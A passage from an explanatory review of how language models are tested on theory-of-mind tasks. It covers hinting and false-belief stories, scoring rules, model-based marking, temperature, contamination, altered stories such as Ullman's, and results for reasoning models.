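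Models may also favour one answer regardless of the story. The *Peer Review Information* for Strachan and colleagues' article in *Nature Human Behaviour* describes an informal check by one reviewer, who asked GPT-4 fifteen times whether someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have. The reviewer supplied no story and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes". A model that answers "yes" regardless of the story would get full marks on any test where "yes" is always correct.

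### Marking by another model

Marking thousands of free answers by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have a second model do it. In *Large language models for autism*, Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with four psychologists as markers of human answers. Twenty-one people, some of them autistic, completed a computer game with eight newly written stories, including two for the hinting task. In one of those two, a man says he has a headache and will take a painkiller, and he isn't hinting at anything. The standard task has no control story of this kind. GPT-4o received the marking instructions, the story and a person's answers, and returned a 1 or a 0 for each answer.

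GPT-4o's marks did not differ significantly from the psychologists' on any of the four types of task. The *p*-value for hinting was .78, so there was no sign that GPT-4o was more lenient or severe. Marking everything with GPT-4o cost 24 cents.

Poglitsch and colleagues describe this as strong agreement, but their statistical test compares the overall distributions of marks, so it doesn't show whether the markers passed the same answers. Two markers could each pass 90 answers out of 100 but fail a different ten. Their averages would be identical, but they would agree on only 80 answers, slightly fewer than the 82 or so expected if each passed 90 at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

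A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the imaginary markers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. The two human raters in Holl-Etten and colleagues' study had kappas between 0.91 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. A similar kappa between GPT-4o and the psychologists would be much better evidence that a model can replace a human marker.

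Newer models may disagree with people, and with one another, about how to mark difficult answers. *CoMMET* (2026), a set of theory of mind tasks that combine text and images, used several models as markers. Human experts then marked 89 answers on which the models had disagreed, and agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 82 per cent of them, GPT 5.4 on 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 on 29 per cent. These were the hardest cases, so each model's overall agreement with people is higher. Still, the choice of marker can change the score when many answers are borderline.

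### One reply under four sets of rules

In another story from the hinting task, Paul is running late for an interview. He tells his wife, Jane, that he wants to wear his blue shirt but it is very creased. Suppose a model is asked what Paul really means and replies, "Paul may be complaining that the shirt isn't ready, he may be wondering what else to wear, or he may want it ironed before he leaves."

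| Rules | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original scoring, lenient marker | 2 out of 2 | The reply mentions that Paul may want the shirt ironed |
| SCOPE scoring | 1 out of 2 | It doesn't say that he wants Jane to iron it |
| All-or-nothing | 0 out of 1 | It doesn't settle on the request |
| Multiple choice | 1 out of 1 | The model picks "He wants Jane to iron the shirt" |

The original rules were written for people, who seldom answer with a list. A stricter marker might reject the list and offer the second hint, that the shirt is in the ironing basket. If the model then chose ironing, it would earn one point. According to McKemey, SCOPE scoring lets the examiner give one point for a partly correct answer without offering the second hint.

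The all-or-nothing mark depends on the marker giving no credit for a meaning the model mentions but doesn't endorse. Strachan and colleagues treated uncertain answers this way in their faux pas test. In the multiple-choice version, the other options might be that Paul wants a new shirt, that he wants Jane to clean his shoes and that he is nervous about the interview. The model's two other interpretations aren't among these options, so its uncertainty no longer affects the score.

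The same reply can therefore earn anywhere from zero to full marks. An instruction to give only the most likely meaning would remove most of these differences in score. Some would remain under SCOPE scoring, which penalises short answers and so gives an advantage to a chat model that writes a paragraph, because the paragraph will probably mention Jane somewhere.

### What counts as a participant

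Strachan and colleagues gave each test to each model in 15 sessions, and Holl-Etten and colleagues ran each of theirs ten times. How much the sessions differ depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how large a part chance plays when the software picks words. If the model gives word *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the software picks that word with probability

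*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Suppose a model gives "basket" a probability of 80 per cent and "box" 20 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "basket" 80 per cent of the time, or in about 12 sessions out of 15. At 0.7, which Strachan and colleagues used for Meta's LLaMA2 models, it picks "basket" 88 per cent of the time, or in about 13 sessions. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks "basket" in all 15. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the score from 80 to 100 per cent without changing the model.

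Scores can also be almost identical across sessions. In Holl-Etten and colleagues' faux pas test, GPT-4's ten English runs averaged 49.6 points out of 54, with a standard deviation of 0.52. Dividing that by the square root of the number of runs gives a standard error of about 0.16 points for the average. A thousand runs would reduce it to about 0.016.

This precision applies only to one model's average on one set of stories with one prompt. Fifteen sessions are more like one person taking the test fifteen times, with no memory of earlier attempts, than like fifteen people taking it once. To find out whether a result holds for language models more widely, a researcher needs to test more models, stories and prompts rather than run more sessions.

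Reliability figures from people don't apply to language models either. Internal consistency depends on lasting differences between respondents, but sessions of one model differ only by chance. If each story is presented in its own conversation, Cronbach's alpha across sessions should therefore be close to zero, even for a model that is nearly always right.

### Stories in the same conversation

Strachan and colleagues presented all the stories of a test in one conversation, so from the second story onwards, the prompt included the earlier stories and the model's answers to them. When a peer reviewer asked why they hadn't started a new conversation for each story, they replied that they wanted the model to take each test as a whole, as people do.

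A model that gets all the items in one conversation can pick up a pattern from the earlier ones. On a test of irony, GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the early items than on the later ones. The same could happen on the hinting task, because every story ends with a request. Putting each story in a separate conversation prevents this. Strachan and colleagues did so in later experiments with stories they had written.

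### Comparing models with people

Strachan and colleagues recruited native English speakers aged 18 to 70, with no history of psychiatric illness or dyslexia, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 50 people took each test, reading the same stories as the models and typing their answers. Across all their experiments, the researchers excluded 13 people who hadn't answered the questions or seemed to have used a language model to answer them.

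This comparison is fairer than one with the 0-to-20 scores in the schizophrenia literature, which come from spoken tests with a second hint. Holl-Etten and colleagues instead took their human scores from earlier publications. The people in those studies presumably never received the instructions that the researchers wrote to stop GPT from rambling, so any difference in scores could come partly from the prompt.

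Hu and colleagues recommend measuring how people do rather than assuming they would get everything right. Even a measured baseline isn't the highest possible score. *CoMMET* reports that adults gave more varied answers than models did and sometimes seemed to overthink the questions. A model that scores higher than the average adult may just be better at giving the answer the marker expects.

### Contamination and new stories

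Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training text. Both tests are at risk because the ten hinting stories are published and many books and articles retell the story of Sally and Anne. A reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour compared the problem to a multiplication test, in which a child who works out 241 × 3,728 can probably multiply, but a machine whose training text contains the answer 10,000 times has shown only that it memorised the answer.

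Hu and colleagues warn of a related problem they call "training away". Researchers publish a story that a commercial model gets wrong, and the developer updates the model with that story. The model then does better on the next test, even if it still solves such problems the same way. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download, because a downloaded copy stays the same.

The usual safeguard against memorised answers is to write new items that keep the logic of a published item but change its content. Strachan and colleagues wrote six new hinting stories and three new false-belief stories. If a model does much worse on the new stories than on the published ones, it has probably memorised some of the published ones. This comparison only works if the new stories are no harder, so people have to take both sets too.

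People found the new hinting stories slightly easier. LLaMA2 also did better on them, while the two GPT models' scores didn't change significantly. These results show no sign of memorisation but don't quite rule it out, because a model that had memorised the published stories could score about the same on both sets if the new ones were easier. The models also answered the new stories last in each conversation, after the ten published ones.

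New items are a better safeguard for the hinting task than for the false-belief task. Each hinting story needs a different answer, so knowing that Rebecca wants a dog doesn't help anyone work out that Paul wants his shirt ironed. Nearly all false-belief stories follow the same pattern as Maxi's, so a model that has learned to name the object's first location will pass even when the researcher changes the names, rooms and objects. Strachan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

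In their true-belief control, the second character moves a *different* object while the first is away. The right answer is still the place where the first character left her own object, so a model that always names the first place in the story passes both this control and the false-belief version. The control does catch a model that always names the last place, but catching one that always names the first requires the usual control, in which the character watches her own object being moved.

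New hinting stories have a weakness too. If a story describes an everyday situation, such as a complaint about heavy bags, the model's training text probably contains many like it, even if no model has seen that exact story.

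## Models that took both tests

In early 2023, two teams separately gave both tests to the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT. Both found that GPT-4 could solve standard false-belief stories, but one found that it did worse than healthy adults on hints and the other found that it did better. Newer models have long since replaced both versions, so the scores are out of date, but the disagreement is still instructive because it may be due more to the researchers' methods than to the models.

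### Opposite results for GPT-4

Brunet-Gouet and colleagues, whose study appeared online in 2023 and in a conference volume in 2024, first tested GPT-3.5. It did badly on the hinting task under both the original and the SCOPE rules, scoring 40 to 45 per cent according to a review by Holl-Etten and colleagues. The review reports scores of 60 to 80 per cent for the versions with extra cues or a direct question about the character's intentions, although only the direct question clearly helped. Most of GPT-3.5's answers listed several interpretations, often including the right one, and some also expressed uncertainty.

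The team also wrote new false-belief and false-photograph stories. GPT-3.5 kept track of where things were and sometimes mentioned a character's mistaken expectation, but it wasn't particularly better or worse on beliefs than on photographs. *Do conversational agents have a theory of mind?* (2023), the first version of the team's report, concluded that ChatGPT could answer direct questions about intentions and beliefs but didn't regularly refer to them otherwise.

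GPT-4 did better, solving first-order and second-order false-belief stories, but it failed when the answer depended on a physical property, such as whether an object was visible, or on more complex inferences. It scored about 67 per cent on the hinting task and needed additional prompts for some of its correct answers. Holl-Etten and colleagues compare this score with about 69 per cent for people with schizophrenia and 80 per cent for healthy adults.

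Strachan and colleagues got a very different result on hints. The table uses the approximate figures that Holl-Etten and colleagues give for both studies.

| Hinting scores | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Healthy adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunet-Gouet and colleagues | 40–45% | 67% | 80% (earlier research) |
| Strachan and colleagues | 90% | 100% | 90% (48 people, same written stories) |

In the second study, GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people (*p* = .04), but the test left little room for a higher score. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from people. LLaMA2-70B, the largest of the three LLaMA2 models in the study, scored well below people.

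The GPT models' similar scores on the published and new hinting stories are only weak evidence against memorisation. The Bayes factors for a difference were 0.61 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, too close to 1 to establish whether the scores differed.

People and models both performed at ceiling on the false-belief task. Strachan and colleagues adapted four stories from the sandbox task, but asked for one of two places instead of a point along a box. All the models said that the character would look where she had left the object. On the new stories, 5 of the 51 people made a mistake, usually with an answer such as "He'll look in the room", which named neither place. The models' scores varied so little that the researchers ran no statistical comparison.

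LLaMA2-70B matched people on the false-belief task but scored well below them on the hinting task. A simple rule is enough to solve the false-belief stories but not the hints, so these results don't show that the model was better at reasoning about beliefs than about intentions.

### Why the hinting scores differ

A difference in method is a more likely explanation for the gap than an improvement OpenAI made to GPT-4 between the two studies. Brunet-Gouet and colleagues used the version labelled 0314, which dates from March 2023, and Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ChatGPT's website in April, so a few weeks of updates would have to account for a rise from 67 per cent to nearly 100. The gap is even larger for GPT-3.5, which suggests that the cause affected both models.

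The choice of human comparison group can affect how well a model seems to do, but not its actual score. That choice doesn't explain the opposite verdicts here, because GPT-4's 67 per cent is below the scores of both groups of healthy adults in the table, and its score of nearly 100 per cent is above them.

How far GPT-4 seems to fall short in the first study depends on the comparison group. The figures of 69 and 80 per cent are very close to the averages Klein and colleagues found for patients and controls under SCOPE scoring. The same people averaged 78 and 90 per cent under the original rules. If GPT-4's 67 per cent came from the original rules, it would fall about 23 points short of healthy adults instead of 13.

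Strachan and colleagues also left out the second, more explicit hint, which should have lowered GPT-4's score and so makes the gap harder to explain. Under the usual rules, a correct answer after the second hint earns half marks. A model that scores 67 per cent under those rules may have got only 34 per cent of its first answers right, if it got all the other stories right after the second hint (34 + 66/2 = 67). If the second hint never helped, 67 per cent of its first answers were right. Without the second hint, the same answers would therefore score between 34 and 67 per cent.

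The remaining possibility is that the studies treated hedged answers differently, which could account for the whole gap. A model might list the right request among several possibilities in all ten stories and settle on it only after a second hint. A marker who accepts such lists would give it 100 per cent in either study, while one who rejects them would give it 50 per cent under the usual rules and zero if there was no second hint.

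Two points support this explanation. In the study where GPT-3.5 scored badly, it mostly gave lists, and GPT-4 needed extra prompts. Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better on hints than on faux pas partly because the hinting task lets a model speculate in free text, whereas the faux pas question requires it to commit to an answer. If so, hedging probably lowered scores less on their hinting task.

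Holl-Etten and colleagues confirmed that hedging need not lower a score. They counted words such as "maybe" separately from correctness. GPT-4 used such words in up to 42 per cent of its answers to their stories, even though they had written the prompt to discourage rambling, and it still scored close to people or above them.

The explanation remains unproven, because GPT-4 may have hedged less in the second study. That study gave it all the stories in one conversation, so it might have learned from the early ones that each remark contained a request. But neither GPT model did significantly better on later hinting stories than on earlier ones, which makes this less likely. Strachan and colleagues have published every answer, so other researchers could mark them twice, first accepting hedged answers and then rejecting them. If GPT-4's score barely changed, the treatment of hedging would not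 be the explanation.

### Models that always give the same answer

Strachan and colleagues found that a biased model can get a high score. LLaMA2-70B outperformed people on their faux pas test, with perfect scores in all but one session. Every story contained a faux pas, and the correct answer to the main question was always that the speaker didn't know the relevant fact, so a model that always attributed ignorance would get full marks.

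To check for this, the researchers wrote six new stories, each with three possible endings. In one story, Michael, once an awkward boy who wrote poetry, meets his former classmate Amanda at a school reunion. In the first ending, Amanda says she hopes the awkward poet from her English class won't be there, evidently not realising she is talking to him. In the second, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, so she must know who he is.

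Each of 900 people answered questions about one version of one story. Each model answered questions about every version 15 times, each time in a new conversation. The table shows how often the people and the models replied that someone had said something they shouldn't have.

| | Faux pas | Neutral remark | Remark implying that the speaker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
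| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2-70B objected to every remark, including the question about the bar. When the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, it also gave similar answers for the neutral remark and the one that implied knowledge, so its success on the original test was misleading. GPT-4's answers changed with the story, much as people's did. But it was more cautious, declining to choose in 42 of 90 answers about neutral remarks, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

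The hinting task has a similar weakness, since every story contains a request. Assuming that there is one isn't enough for full marks, because the model must also identify it. This requirement may be why LLaMA2-70B did badly on hints despite doing so well on faux pas. But a model that got all ten stories right might still mistake ordinary complaints for requests, and the standard stories wouldn't reveal that error.

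*Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) uses a set of six tests called EPITOME, which includes stories like the one about Jonathan and the broken heater. The question is whether the speaker is making a request. The researchers counted "yes" as correct when the speaker didn't know about the obstacle, and "no" when he did.

The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, but without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for replies people prefer. Jones and colleagues chose it to find out how much theory of mind a system could learn from language alone. They compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". "Yes" was more probable for every story, so the model scored exactly 50 per cent.

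People's accuracy was only 62 per cent, and the difference from GPT-3's was not statistically significant. But people were clearly less likely to think the speaker was making a request when the speaker knew about the obstacle. GPT-3 showed no significant tendency to do the same.

A bias towards "Yes" could have hidden some sensitivity to what the speaker knew. For example, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 90 per cent when the speaker doesn't know about the obstacle and 60 per cent when he does. It would score only 50 per cent because it always favoured "Yes", even though the speaker's knowledge affected its probabilities. Jones and colleagues found no significant shift of this kind, but with only 16 pairs of stories, they could have missed a small one.

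The false-belief test in EPITOME used 192 passages based on 12 stories. In half of them, the character knew that the object had moved. The researchers also varied which place each passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last, so a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the first or always choosing the last. GPT-3 got 74 per cent right, compared with 83 per cent for people, and the probabilities it gave the places changed significantly with what the character knew.

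The same model therefore took account of what a character knew when predicting where he would look, but apparently not when interpreting a remark. This is better evidence of a difference between beliefs and hints than comparing scores on the two standard tests, because both sets of stories included versions that changed what the character knew. Smaller versions of GPT-3 showed a similar difference. Their accuracy on false beliefs rose with model size from 51 to about 60 per cent, but their accuracy on indirect requests stayed near 50 per cent.

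GPT-3 also did better than 73 per cent of people on questions about the mental states in the Hemingway story. People who answered these questions well were more influenced by a speaker's knowledge when interpreting a request. GPT-3 answered them well but wasn't noticeably influenced by the speaker's knowledge, so a relationship between two test scores in people doesn't necessarily hold for a model. These results concern a model from before ChatGPT and don't show that later models share its bias.

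### Larger sets of questions

Ten hinting stories are too few to measure small differences between models. For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 multiple-choice questions from scratch, including 103 on hints and 600 on false beliefs. They took ideas from social media posts, such as people's descriptions of hints they had understood. They wrote the questions in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate them into English, and checked the translations. The human scores come from twenty graduate students, who answered only in Chinese.

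| | Hints, Chinese | Hints, English | False beliefs, Chinese | False beliefs, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.1% | Not tested | 86.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 79.6% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 scored lower on hints than on false beliefs, while people did the opposite. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 did better than people on false beliefs, but on hints it scored only 88.3 per cent in Chinese (91 correct answers out of 103, compared with 100 for people) and 82.5 per cent in English. The two versions of GPT-3.5 scored about 60 per cent.

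Chen and colleagues attribute the models' success on false beliefs to the familiar template of these stories, so they don't treat outscoring people on this task as evidence of human-level theory of mind. They also scored the whole set more strictly, requiring correct answers to every question about a story. Every model's average score fell by at least 20 percentage points, compared with 13.6 points for people.

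Asking the models to reason step by step hardly changed GPT-4's hinting scores but lowered GPT-3.5's. In Chinese, the scores of GPT-3.5's two versions fell from 60 and 61 per cent to 42 and 47 per cent. These were chat models told to reason, so the result may not apply to later models trained to do so.

GPT-4 scored lower on the hints in *ToMBench* than on those in Strachan and colleagues' free-text test, although the multiple-choice format should have made them easier by always including the correct interpretation. The wrong options in *ToMBench* were deliberately plausible, and a model had to choose one answer, so it couldn't earn credit by listing several. The stories were also different, so it's impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the format.

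A much larger test covers models up to late 2025. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models more than 8,500 multiple-choice questions from 46 tasks, in both Chinese and English. They asked each question five times with the options in different orders, and told the models to answer without explaining their reasoning.

One of the 99 hinting questions is about Chen Wei, a student who buys a half-price roast chicken during an outbreak of bird flu. At the checkout, the woman behind him asks whether he has heard any news recently. The correct answer is that she is hinting the chicken may not be safe. Her hint is a warning rather than a request, so *CogToM* tests a wider range of hints than the original ten stories. Answering also requires knowing or guessing why bird flu would make someone worry about a cooked chicken.

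Two graduate students independently answered each question. They chose the same option for 83 per cent of the hinting questions, compared with 96 per cent of those about a moved object. A third person reviewed the results and found that 11 per cent of the hinting questions had a faulty question or answer, and the researchers revised or discarded these. The figures illustrate that hints leave more to interpretation than false-belief stories do, even with only four answers to choose from.

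GPT-5.1, one of the 22 models, had written most of the questions and proposed answers to them, working from a small set of human-written examples. The researchers then reviewed questions where the annotators disagreed with GPT-5.1 or reported a problem. This review may have removed some questions that GPT-5.1 would have been marked wrong on. Any advantage can't have been overwhelming, because some of Alibaba's Qwen models did about as well or better. But stories written by one language model might be easier for other language models than stories written by people, which would raise all the scores.

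Across all 46 tasks, accuracy rose from 45–55 per cent for the LLaMA2 models of 2023 to more than 80 per cent for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. The questions in established tasks, including hints and first-order false beliefs, were mostly very easy. On a large share of them, average accuracy across all 22 models was between 90 and 100 per cent. That average includes the weak early models, so these questions can hardly distinguish between recent ones. But this result combines all the established tasks, so it isn't enough to conclude that models score close to the maximum on hints in particular.

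Some less familiar questions were much harder. Models were about 15 per cent less accurate on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. The typical model was right only about 20 per cent of the time on questions about what someone standing elsewhere could see, although human annotators found the answers obvious. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on questions about emotions that a character was hiding, but only 62 per cent on a task about how people's knowledge depends on what they see.

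## Models on false-belief stories and their variants

Since GPT-4 reached the ceiling on standard false-belief stories in 2023, researchers have learned more from altered ones. The container may be transparent, or someone may tell the character about the move, so a model can't succeed just by naming the place where the object used to be.

### Forty tasks and a strict rule

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) started the debate by giving eleven models 40 newly written tasks, half with unexpected transfers and half with unexpected contents. The figures here come from his later revision, made in response to critics and reviewers.

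Each task consists of eight short scenarios. One is a false-belief story. In one task, for example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Three are true-belief controls, in which Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. The other four are the same stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. After each scenario the model completes two sentences, one about the facts and one about what Sam believes. The model fails the task if any of the sixteen completions is wrong.

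GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent. A task counts as solved only if the model gets all eight scenarios right, so a model that gets each scenario right with probability *p*, independently of the others, would solve *p*⁸ of the tasks.

| Scenarios right | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 82% | 20% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 96.5% | 75% |
| 99% | 92% |

If its errors were independent, a model that got 90 per cent of scenarios right would solve fewer than half the tasks, because solving a task requires getting every scenario in it right. Real errors probably cluster, because a confusing story can lead to errors in all its versions. At the extreme, GPT-4 could have failed every scenario in a quarter of the tasks and none in the rest, which would mean it got only 75 per cent of scenarios right.

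The rule also complicates Kosinski's evidence about the controls. The OpenAI model davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 60 per cent of the tasks when he counted only the false-belief story and its swapped version, and 20 per cent when he added the six control scenarios. The larger number of scenarios could explain this drop by itself. Solving 60 per cent of tasks with two scenarios implies about 77 per cent accuracy on each, and a model with that accuracy would solve only about 13 per cent of tasks with eight. The controls needn't have been harder for davinci-003 than the false-belief stories, so the drop doesn't show that the model assumed the character was always wrong.

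Kosinski compared GPT-4's 75 per cent with the performance of six-year-olds in earlier research, but those children didn't have to pass eight scenarios in a row, as Kosinski required of GPT-4. Many of the four- to seven-year-olds in Schidelko and Rakoczy's study passed a false-belief story and then failed ordinary true-belief ones, so six-year-olds would probably do much worse under Kosinski's rule.

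He also found that models' scores on the two types of task correlated at .98, and suggested that a single ability underlies both. However, his eleven models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two language tests would correlate across such a range, just as almost any two skills do across children of different ages.

### Ullman's alterations

Kosinski's first version had no true-belief controls, and Ullman (2023) soon replied to it in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman took two of the stories that davinci-003 had passed and made four changes to each. In the altered stories, either the character has no good reason to hold the false belief or the question is about someone who knows the truth.

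| Change to the story | The model's answer about the belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read the label | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam it's popcorn, and she believes him | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| John's cat moves between transparent containers | The first container | 94% |
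| The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around | The first container | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The first container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The first container | 99% |

The model did not fail in every case. When the sentence about the transparent bag was "She loves eating", it favoured the correct answer, "popcorn", at 58 per cent. Ullman had originally reported "chocolate" for this sentence too, but found that an extra space in the prompt had changed the model's answer.

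Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 problems like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99 per cent, but it evidently hasn't learned to multiply, because someone who knows the procedure can apply it to larger numbers.

Kosinski replied that eight hand-picked variants of two stories can't show how often a model fails. A failure can also have a cause unrelated to the ability being tested. A child may get an intelligence-test question wrong because she has never heard of a regatta, and a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency.

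Ullman's argument depends on each altered story having one right answer that people reliably give.

Ullman also rejected Kosinski's dilemma that either models that pass these tests have a theory of mind or the tests don't measure one in people. Ullman thinks the tests can be valid for children while a machine's pass remains suspect, because we also consider what produces the behaviour. For example, we ignore a recorded "have a nice day", though it would be rude to ignore a person who said it.

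### The same alterations given to people

Strachan and colleagues tested Ullman's assumption that nobody with a theory of mind would have trouble with the changes. They wrote three transfer stories in five versions each, the standard one and four based on Ullman's changes to the story of the cat. In one set, Lucy puts orange juice in a cupboard and Mia moves it to the fridge. Each of 757 people read a single story, and each model answered each story 15 times in separate conversations.

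GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the containers were transparent, when the object was on them instead of in them, and when Mia had told Lucy about her plan. People failed two of the four altered versions, the one with transparent containers and the one with the object on top. Like the models, they tended to say that Lucy would look where she had left the juice.

In both versions, Lucy can correct her belief only after she walks in. The question is where she will look when she comes home, and a reader could reasonably answer that she will head straight for the cupboard. These versions are therefore poor evidence against a model.

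The version with the phone call is better evidence, because people passed it and GPT-4 didn't. The wording may have contributed to GPT-4's failure. The story still includes the line that Lucy "doesn't know what happened" while she was away, although Mia has told her what was going to happen. People evidently gave more weight to the call.

Strachan and colleagues didn't give people the altered stories about the bag, so their results don't justify a model's prediction that Sam will be fooled by a label she wrote herself.

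### Seeing and recognising

GPT-4 still made errors in the contents task when the container was transparent. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which it went wrong. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Pi and colleagues added one missing step at a time and sampled 20 answers to each version of each story.

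| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so at 20 per cent GPT-4 was systematically choosing the label. Explaining transparency didn't help, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that models might not know what the word means. Stating that Anna recognised the contents helped a lot, but stating that she recognised the label helped much less, even though it made the story just as long.

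Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns but failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. A less favourable interpretation is that GPT-4 could use Anna's mental state when the story stated that she recognises the ice cream, but couldn't reliably infer it, as the test was supposed to require.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suggest that developers may have trained newer models on false-belief tasks. A model trained this way would attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story resembles the familiar ones, even if the container is transparent. But people made the same error in Strachan and colleagues' transfer stories without any such training, so researchers can't infer the cause from the error alone. More usefully, the letter also suggests testing models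 on stories with a different structure, not only with new names and objects.

### Stories designed to be hard

Writing altered stories by hand is slow. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that generates stories and questions. It uses A*, a search method that tries the most promising options first, to find stories that are hard for a model.

A low score on stories chosen in this way doesn't show how often the model fails in general. Suppose it gets 95 per cent of all such stories right. A search through 1,000 of them would find about 50 failures, and on a test of only those 50 the model would score zero. Such tests are useful for finding out what goes wrong. ExploreToM, for example, revealed that models were poor at state tracking, which means keeping account of what has changed as the story goes on. A model that loses track of the object will fail a question about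 beliefs for the same reason as a child who fails the memory or reality question.

Training a model on the generated stories raised its scores on well-known tests by up to 29 percentage points. Ullman had warned in 2023 that developers could train models on the output of any published story generator, and that higher scores would then be weak evidence of what a model had learned.

*Explore Theory of Mind* also disagrees with Kosinski about ordinary text, arguing that it rarely requires theory of mind, so developers have to create text that does. Kosinski thinks models could acquire something like theory of mind as a by-product of learning language, because people write so much about characters with different beliefs.

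### Reasoning models on altered stories

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered without the long intermediate reasoning of later models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several reasoning models on stories based on Ullman's changes. The stories were new because the models might have seen the originals in training. Each story had two questions, and the researchers gave full marks only when both the answer and the reasoning were right. The table separates the two changes on which people had also failed from the other five with reported results.

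| Model | Five other stories | Transparent containers, transfer story | Object *on* the containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The four reasoning models avoided most of the earlier failures. All four got full marks on the story in which someone phones the character about the move, a version that GPT-4 had failed and people had passed. They also did well on the transparent-box version of the contents task. The remaining failures were on the two transfer stories that people also get wrong.

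De Haan and colleagues think the models failed these two because the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. This doesn't fit well with the human results, since people can picture a room and still gave the same answer. The new stories are also less clear than Ullman's. His version with the cat on the basket states that John looks around the room. In the new version, Adu comes back after someone has moved his flower from a chest to a suitcase, but the story never mentions that he looks around, so "on the chest" is a defensible answer.

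In its reasoning, Claude called the flower story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look where he had left the flower, without considering whether he would see it. A model can therefore recognise the type of story but miss the detail that makes a particular story different.

Reasoning seemed to help. In another story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues infer that reasoning makes a model more reliable at reaching answers it could already find, rather than giving it a new way of thinking about minds. The evidence is limited because each change was tested with only one story. GPT-5 also lost marks on a question with no obvious answer, about which way a driver who can't read will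 turn at a signpost. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

### Too many false beliefs

De Haan and colleagues also discuss Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues' 2025 results on ParaphrasedToMi, a larger set of reworded Sally-Anne stories. These results point to a different weakness in some reasoning models.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
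| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o3-mini have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. With more effort, o3-mini became nearly perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, while its average score hardly changed. A researcher who used only false-belief stories would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem. The full o1 model, by contrast, did better on true beliefs at higher effort, though it still got only 49 per cent right.

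Four-year-olds show the same pattern, passing false-belief stories but failing true-belief ones, and the same two explanations could apply to models. A model may answer as if characters in these stories are usually wrong, or as if a question that seems too easy must be a trick. Some of the true-belief stories may also be ambiguous, and giving the same stories to people would help to rule this out.

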